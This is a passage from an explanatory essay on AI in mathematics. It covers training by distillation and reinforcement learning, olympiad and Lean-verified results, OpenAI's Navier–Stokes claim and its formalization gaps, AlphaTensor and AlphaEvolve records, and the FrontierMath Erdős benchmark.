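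The simple loop also contains much human design. People built its search tools, wrote its long prompts and decided how it recovers from errors, and human contributors wrote thousands of the results in Mathlib. Moalla and colleagues accept this and argue that people currently help more by designing the interface than by telling the model how to search for a proof. Their experiments support this narrower version of the lesson well, at least for proofs that fit in a single file, but didn't cover larger projects, where many agents may have to work on different files and share results.

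The general models' training is harder to assess. Where they could, Moalla and colleagues used models that predate the problems or their solutions, to reduce the risk of memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in h1, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six from the 2026 IMO. This is good evidence that the models can prove theorems they haven't seen, but their developers could still have trained them extensively on Lean and on strategies for dividing up a proof. In that case, the models' weights would already contain some of the specialization that h1 leaves out of the harness.

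## How search and specialist training move into general models

General models may match specialized provers partly because their developers trained them on the products of search, mainly in two ways. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions that a search or a larger model has found. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program checks the model's own attempts and sets the reward.

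### Training on what passes

Distillation starts from problems $x_i$ with solutions $y_i$ that passed a check, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model writes solution $y_i$ given problem $x_i$. AlphaZero uses the same kind of loss to learn to imitate its own search.

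Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs no stored solutions. It maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where the reward $r$ is 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails, so $J$ is simply the share of attempts that pass. A common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one an advantage

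$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose a model can take three approaches to a problem, A, B and C, and only A leads to a passing solution. It makes ten attempts, two with A, three with B and five with C. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the two successful attempts have an advantage of 2 and the eight failures have −0.5. In the table, the model is represented by three adjustable numbers, one per approach, and each method takes one training step of the same size. The distillation data contain only solutions that use A.

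| Approach | Passes | Before training | After a distillation step | After a reinforcement learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| B | No | 30% | 23% | 27% |
| C | No | 50% | 31% | 41% |

A second reinforcement learning step would bring A to 48% if the attempts were in the new proportions. The larger increase under distillation depends on how the example is set up, and it doesn't count the computation needed to find the solutions.

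If all ten attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. But with distillation, a long search might find one solution in 10,000 attempts, and the model can train on that solution.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, as in the table. They found that distillation from a stronger model did add new solutions. In *ProRL*, however, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that models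 trained with longer reinforcement learning solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

### Search inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a long working text, before it answers. The checker grades only the answer, but training reinforces every token in a successful attempt. If attempts that test a result and go back to an earlier step succeed more often, the model will gradually test and backtrack more, even without being shown examples of this. This is a kind of search in which one model proposes steps, evaluates them and selects what to try next within a single text.

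DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made the best-known case for bringing specialist training into general models. The team trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check, without worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

The same team had also tried tree search and reported that it failed. They divided answers into steps, used a value model to guide a search through those steps, and trained on what the search found. But text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. When the team limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value model to judge unfinished arguments. They concluded that tree search could improve answers when a model is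 in use, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own search remained a major challenge. They added that their failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

Later work suggests that the problem was that setup, not tree search in general. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reported better average results than any earlier model of that size, using less than a fifth of the computing time needed for the alternative of training longer. AlphaProof's search also succeeds, but Lean checks every tactic, and a tactic is a much more meaningful unit than a token. Tree search also helped on some of the problems Gupta and colleagues tested, where an evaluator could score whole programs exactly, though TTT-Discover's further refinements brought no consistent gain.

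DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning and distillation. The team sampled many answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones, and used them as training examples for the final R1. They also used about 800,000 of R1's examples to train smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Finding good reasoning apparently takes a strong model and a lot of computation, but a much smaller model can then copy it.

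### The mathematical olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers something like a natural experiment, because specialized systems took part in 2024 and general models a year later.

| Year | System | Result | Time | Language and tools | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 of 42 points | Up to three days for a problem | Formal languages, with translation by people | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
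| 2025 | Advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language | Official IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI reasoning model | 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Ordinary language, no tools or internet | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in the h1 loop | All six problems, no point score | No contest time limit | Lean, with search tools | Lean and a separate proof checker |

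Both 2025 systems scored exactly the gold-medal threshold by solving every problem except the last, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with tiles. The rise from 28 to 35 points represents only one more solved problem, on a different exam. The shorter time and the lack of translation are better evidence of progress.

Google's score is official. OpenAI's is the company's own claim, but it published its proofs so that anyone could check them. Official grading covers only the answers, and the olympiad's organizers stressed that they couldn't validate the methods, the amount of computing used or whether people had helped.

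It's also debatable how general the 2025 models were. Google said it had trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques on data that included theorem proving, given it a curated collection of high-quality solutions, and added general advice on olympiad problems to its instructions. The model also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before combining them. OpenAI said its result came from general advances in reinforcement learning and in the use of computation while the model is answering, but released few details. Soon afterwards, Google offered subscribers a faster version of Deep Think, which reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests.

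That summer, other researchers showed how much a harness could still add. In a paper first published as *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the public Gemini 2.5 Pro write a proof, check it for errors, and revise it until the proof repeatedly passed the model's own review. This procedure solved five of the six problems, while choosing the best of 32 separate answers from the same model earned only about 32% of the points. So the model could propose and criticize the necessary arguments, but it didn't yet do enough of either within a single answer.

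For the 2026 contest, Moalla and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol themselves, once per problem, using formal statements written by the company Axiom. Lean accepted a complete proof of every problem, which is strong evidence that the solutions are correct, but the runs took place outside the contest and had a spending limit instead of a time limit. The closest comparison is AlphaProof's 2024 run, in which a specialized network also had to prove its solutions in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, and it also proved the geometry that AlphaProof had left to another system. The 2025 results aren't directly comparable, because a model that checks its work with Lean gets far more feedback than one writing in ordinary language.

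### Training during a search, and on its traces

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover add a learning step to program search by training the model on each batch of scored programs while it is still working on the problem. This makes small open models much more useful. ThetaEvolve reports improving on the best known result for a circle-packing problem with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

TTT-Discover also changes what the model learns to aim for. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, but someone looking for a record needs only one excellent program. TTT-Discover therefore maximizes a quantity of the form

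$$\log \mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{\beta r}\,]$$

which gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose one kind of program always scores 0.8, while another scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has a much better average, 0.8 against 0.2. With $\beta = 10$, however, the first has a value of 8.0 and the second about 8.4, so training favours the risky kind.

People keep little from such a run except the program it found. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, point out that both systems adapt the weights to a single task and discard the changes once it is solved. Those changes may still be useful for other tasks. ThetaEvolve's developers reported that their trained models also made faster progress on problems they hadn't trained on, though the developers tested only a handful.

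Lee and colleagues tried to train models to retain what can be learned from search. They ran OpenEvolve on 371 tasks in ten groups, including competitive programming, mathematical problems, code for graphics processors and formulas for scientific data. A large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, proposed changes to the programs. This produced 172,997 steps, each recording the earlier program, the scores and feedback available to the model, and the new program it wrote. After removing faulty records, they used the remaining steps, about 157,000, to train the Finch models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters.

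Only 39% of the recorded steps improved the score, while 41% made it worse. The choice of steps greatly affected the results in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows these results for three mathematical problems.

| Training data | Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
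|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.4036 | 1.5177 | 0.8980 |
| Only steps that improved the score | 0.3812 | 1.5154 | 0.9001 |
| All steps | 0.4921 | 1.5186 | 0.8789 |

The small model got worse on all three problems when it imitated everything the large model did, but got better when it imitated only the improvements. The verifier's scores therefore provided useful information that the large model's example alone did not.

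Some of what the models learned transferred to new tasks. On 22 tasks left out of the training data, the Finch models beat their original versions by an average of 10.2%. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 raised performance on held-out tasks by 14.1%, which is consistent with the models learning something that different tasks share. In one programming task, a Finch model borrowed methods from recommender systems and numerical optimization, while the original model kept returning to a single strategy.

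It's harder to tell whether the Finch models learned to search or picked up useful techniques from a model more than 40 times their size. Either would help on new tasks, but only learning to search would show that the skill had moved from the harness into the weights. The training tasks also included AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and variants of Erdős problems, so some held-out tasks may have closely resembled them. The Finch models still worked inside a search harness during these tests. Training made them better at proposing changes, while the harness did the rest as before.

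### How much have general models absorbed?

Specialized systems may be temporary, because general models may eventually learn to do whatever the specialists could. The cost figures for h1 support part of this claim. Its loop stayed the same while the models improved, so the price of reaching a given score roughly indicates how much search each model needs. On the research problems in FC100-solved, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's 66 solutions with a spending limit of under $9 per problem, compared with $25 for Gemini. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, Gemini solved 81 at $113 per problem and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38. Prices reflect more than computation, but differences this large probably mean that the newer model needs less search.

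An elaborate workflow can become unnecessary in the same way. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam, Numina-Lean-Agent switched to a special procedure in which a coordinator assigned parts of the proof to other agents, with a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. Moalla and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 alone solved the problem in h1 for $81.52.

These results don't show where the models got the skill. The models could have learned it from general reinforcement learning, from proofs that specialized systems wrote, or from solutions that people were hired to write. Laboratories seldom disclose enough to tell which. Google's account of the 2025 olympiad mentions theorem-proving data without specifying whether AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry produced any of it. If they did, the general model would partly be a distilled version of those specialized systems, and progress in another field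 might first require a specialized system for that field.

A model that answers without a verifier may still have needed one during training. R1-Zero improved because a program could compare its answers with the correct ones or run its code against tests. This method can't reward answers to tasks that have no such check. DeepSeek made its finished model, R1, useful for other work by using different training data and a learned model of human preferences.

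The strongest results still use search. Across the h1 experiments, single successful attempts took up to 95 hours and 1,123 rounds of condensing notes and continuing. As models improve, they need less search on a given problem, but so far developers have also used them to attempt harder problems with more search.

### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest example so far is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow can break down. In the company's solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks and accelerates,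 reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This would prove statements C and D of the official problem, the two versions in which the equations break down.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

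The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers put the cost of running the agents in the millions of dollars.

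This arrangement looks a lot like FunSearch's islands, except that each candidate is a line of mathematical argument, and the agents and researchers had to judge which ones were promising without an automatic score. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was built only for mathematics, so it may well have been general-purpose. But OpenAI hasn't reported how far one agent, or a hundred, would have got on the same problem. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the better model and how much from the scale of the search and the researchers' choices.

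The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute would take its time evaluating the proof. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Later that month, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page written proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

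In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. They illustrate the general problem with the polynomial $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$, which is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this based on the factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, instead, so Lean accepted a valid proof even though the written argument was wrong.

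OpenAI's written proof and its Lean version differ in subtler ways. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. A later estimate of the fluid's pressure has a different bound and a different proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check supports the theorem but leaves the paper's own reasoning unchecked. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

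A stronger result may make this proof less important. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a flow can break down with no outside force. The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that their argument depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution has also had less outside checking than Alpöge's AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on the same day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the formal statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. People have not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not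 decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report from after Alpöge's announcement.

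## Records in mathematics and algorithms where no human skill scale exists

Open problems in mathematics have no scale of human skill, so when an AI system solves one that had defeated every mathematician, the result doesn't show that AI has passed the top of a human range. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres for the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, one more than the earlier record, and mathematicians have proved that the number can't exceed 868. Nobody has given this problem to a thousand people and recorded how far each of them got, so there is no beginner level or percentile to compare the result with.

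It's also unclear how many people AlphaEvolve overtook. AlphaCode's 46th percentile came from contests with thousands of entrants, but a mathematical record may have had three serious attempts or three hundred, and people who fail seldom publish. Forecasters need two dates to calculate a crossing time, and a new record gives them only the date when AI beat the best published result.

### Strassen's method

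Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers, and multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his seven products:

$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_2 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
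p_3 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & p_6 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
p_7 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})
\end{aligned}$$

Adding and subtracting these gives the four entries of the result:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= p_5+p_4-p_2+p_6 & c_{12} &= p_2+p_1\\
c_{21} &= p_6+p_3 & c_{22} &= p_5+p_7+p_1-p_3
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are −2, 24, 35, −30, 65, 8 and 22. The top-left entry of the product matrix is 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19, the same as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

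Strassen's method needs more additions than the ordinary one, but it also works when the entries are themselves matrices, because it never swaps the order of a product, which would change the result. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so the method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with seven block products of seven multiplications each, or 49 multiplications instead of the ordinary method's 64.

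A method that multiplies *n* × *n* matrices with *R* multiplications can be applied recursively to larger ones, and the total for *N* × *N* matrices grows like $N^{\log_n R}$. The exponent is about 2.807 for a 4 × 4 method with 49 multiplications and 2.792 for one with 48. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the count would drop by nearly 10%, from about 282 million to 255 million. Extra additions and memory use could cancel that saving.

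### AlphaTensor's 47 and AlphaEvolve's 48

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that treats the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of 0s and 1s that records which pairs of entries from the two matrices contribute to each entry of their product. Each move subtracts a pattern that stands for one multiplication, and the player has to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Every game that reaches all zeros gives a correct method, so no separate check is necessary.

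AlphaTensor uses a trained network and tree search, like AlphaZero. Most versions of the game have more than 10^12 possible moves, so the network samples moves instead of rating all of them. The team produced extra training examples by working backwards, much as AlphaGeometry's developers did. They picked random moves and added up the patterns to get a table with a known solution. Training on these tables and the real ones together worked much better than training on either alone.

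For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found more than 14,000 new methods with 49 multiplications and none with fewer. It did better on some other sizes, such as a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix, where it reduced the record in ordinary arithmetic from 80 multiplications to 76.

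AlphaEvolve's method from 2025 needs 48 multiplications and uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

| Year | Method for 4 × 4 matrices | Multiplications | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | All the number systems below |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Arithmetic modulo 2 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers |
| 2025 | Dumas and colleagues | 48 | Rational, real and complex numbers, but not arithmetic modulo 2 |

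*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's method as the first to use 48 multiplications for complex numbers and also for real ones. Both claims need qualifying. Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper. His paper used nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique.

Dumas and colleagues produced the version without complex numbers. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between two factors leaves the product unchanged. This changes a method's coefficients but not its number of multiplications. Applied to Strassen's method, it can introduce unnecessary complex numbers. The team suspected that the complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's method were also unnecessary, and they found a change of this kind that removed them.

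AlphaTensor, a trained specialist, scored 49 and AlphaEvolve, a hybrid built on general models, scored 48, but these scores don't show which one searches better. AlphaTensor could use only coefficients from a short list, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, and it didn't search over complex numbers, so it could not have found AlphaEvolve's method. The two systems are also nearly three years apart, and I know of no test that gave them equal computing power.

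AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve differed much more clearly in how they were prepared for the task. AlphaTensor needed a new network design, synthetic games and training from scratch. Fawzi and colleagues could then adapt it to related problems, such as finding methods that run fast on a particular chip, but only if the problem involved breaking down a table of this kind. AlphaEvolve needed a starting program and an evaluator, and its users have since applied the same system to dozens of unrelated problems.

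### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

The largest survey of those problems is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several, though their summary doesn't give exact counts. They also report the cases where it fell short.

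An improvement can be judged against the gap between the old record and the proven limit, as the table does for five of the problems. Autocorrelation inequalities concern how a function combines with shifted copies of itself. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. For example, the differences within {0, 1, 4, 6} cover 1 to 6. The score is the square of the set's size divided by *n*, which is 16/6, or about 2.67, in this example. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that covers 1 to 6,166.

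| Problem | Proven limit | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.379005 | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.1% |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 868 | 592 | 593 | 0.4% |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 3% |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.434 | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | 8% |
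| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 1 | 0.8892 | 0.961 | 65% |

These shares are only a rough guide. A gap can be wide because the record is poor or because nobody has proved a tighter limit. If 593 is the true maximum in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve closed the whole remaining gap.

The last row shows how quickly such a record can be broken. In a quick first experiment, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then beat the AI system, reaching 0.9016 with gradient-based optimization, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts a solution in the direction that improves it fastest. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve run for longer. Within hours it also found gradient-based methods, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. Which method held the record at a given time depended a lot on who had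 last used more computing time.

Other methods don't always match AlphaEvolve's results. Damek Davis tried a range of optimization methods on the first autocorrelation inequality and couldn't improve on AlphaEvolve's 1.5032. However, beating the earlier record had cost only a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model, which suggests that the earlier record wasn't very hard to beat.

Some of the gains also needed expert help. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record for difference bases until the team gave it code for a known construction called Singer difference sets. On the first autocorrelation inequality, they told it about the optimization method behind the previous record. They found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it.

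They acknowledge the method's limits. It searches for examples, so it can raise the lower bound of 593 but not reduce the upper bound of 868, which takes a proof about every possible arrangement. It can also struggle when near misses earn no credit, as with the touching cylinders. They think it is best at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. If they are right, many of its records reflect how little attention the problems had received.

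### How long, how hard, how much

Without a skill scale, people tend to judge a record by how long the old one stood, which is easy to look up but can mislead badly. Strassen's record of 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices stood for over 50 years, but for much of that time nobody had a practical way to run an automated search for a better one. Fawzi and colleagues knew of no earlier automated approach that could handle matrices of this size, where the number of possible moves is 10^10 times as large as for 3 × 3.

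The effort that experts put into a problem would be a better guide, but hardly anyone records it. The number of papers on a problem and the cash prizes that Erdős offered give some idea, since his prizes reflected how hard or important he thought a problem was. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems that uses mathematicians' opinions to grade each problem's significance. This can separate a major result from a curiosity, but opinions about difficulty are least reliable before anyone has seen a solution.

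The size of the gain has the drawbacks already mentioned, and it doesn't apply to conjectures, which are either settled or not. A success rate avoids this. If researchers choose a list of problems before anyone runs a system on them, they can at least count how many it solves and record the cost.

### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. Bloom went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and chose those he considered hardest and most interesting. Each had to be hard enough that a person who solved it could publish the solution in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems, all stated in Lean.

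Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it, and no human help. It ran as a general-purpose agent with a command line, mathematical software and a copy of the literature up to 2022, and it could delegate work to subagents. In earlier tests on open conjectures about integer sequences, neither access to the literature nor the more elaborate agent had improved on the results of a basic agent.

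A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and chance alone could easily explain the difference between two and zero.

Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various settings. The table includes all of Astra's attempts at the problems it solved, both during and after the benchmark run.

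| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved both problems from the benchmark run, 74 and 126, every time, so its benchmark score was probably not due to luck. Problem 1 doesn't count toward the score because even the cheaper successful attempt cost more than the $300 limit.

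Problem 1, probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two such as {1, 2, 4, 8} have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős believed that in such a set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Although the problem had been open for 95 years, one successful attempt cost less than the only success on problem 571.

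Cost estimates also depend on whether failures are reported. The cheapest successes on each of the five problems cost $1,586 in total. All the attempts, including 172 failures on 56 other conjectures, cost over $220,000. A laboratory that announced only the five cheapest successes would be telling the truth, but readers would underestimate the cost by a factor of more than 100. The benchmark run itself cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

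By October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The total isn't a benchmark score, since it counts solutions by anyone, on any budget, but it suggests that the 3% score reflects the $300 budget more than the abilities of the best systems.

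The list includes only problems that every mathematician who tried them had failed to solve, so the human score started at zero. Even a score of 100% therefore wouldn't show where AI falls in the range of human skill. An AI system might solve several of these problems and still do worse than a typical number theorist on the much larger set of problems that number theorists have already solved.

A project called First Proof comes a little closer to a human comparison. It uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published, so at least one person is known to have solved each one. In its second round, 7 of the 10 problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems. The project still has no range of human scores, but the organizers could get one by also giving the problems to other mathematicians.

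### Known solutions and the wrong problem

Counting failures doesn't help if the solution was already in the literature. Erdős problem 728 is a borderline case. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, January 2026) described it as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced the proof. Nobody had published the result before, but it was perhaps only a short step from what experts already knew, because the strategy is close to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance soon extended his own method to reach similar results.

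Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture. A model can't copy a complete published solution to an open problem, but it's hard to measure how much of a new proof comes from old ones. The same difficulty arose when AlphaEvolve constructed Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Its construction in four dimensions was nearly the same as one in a published paper, although Georgiev and colleagues hadn't given it that paper.

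Problem 728 was also hard to state properly. The problem is to determine how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. If *b* = *n*, the two expressions are equal for every *a*, so *a* + *b* − *n* can be as large as you like and the problem is trivial. The version that the AI system solved requires *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by some fixed proportion. Someone had to choose this reading, which seems a reasonable interpretation of what Erdős meant.

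Lean can verify a proof, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. AlphaProof Nexus's nine proofs address seven Erdős problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on the definition of density. The other two are still open, because Nexus settled two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

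For the new benchmark, Bloom picked the version of each ambiguous problem that he thought best captured its spirit, and he reviewed the 18 machine-translated statements. The remaining errors may well make the models look worse than they are. A model can find a correct argument and still fail because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument needs, so the model has to prove that result too within the same $300 budget.

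## Criteria for calling a system a generalist or a specialist

A forecaster who wants to use any of these results has to decide which earlier cases they resemble. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is to die within ten years. The rate is 5% for all men his age, 12% for the smokers and 2% for the marathon runners. He belongs to all three groups, so the insurer can't tell from the rates alone which one to use.

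Many philosophers saw this as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency within a group. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that it affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to expect. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. On this view, the man has one chance of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, but no single unconditional chance. Hájek conceded that the insurer still has to choose which one to act on.

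The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but narrow classes of AI systems soon become too small to provide them. The narrowest class for AlphaProof might be provers that learned Lean through reinforcement learning, and only a handful exist. A forecaster therefore has to use a wider class, and calling AlphaProof a specialist or a generalist determines whether that class is game programs or language models.

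### Published definitions of generality

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (Morris et al., 2023) rates progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It rates how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at the 90th and a Virtuoso system at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach its level across most tasks, but a narrow one only has to reach it in its own domain. AlphaGo, for example, counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

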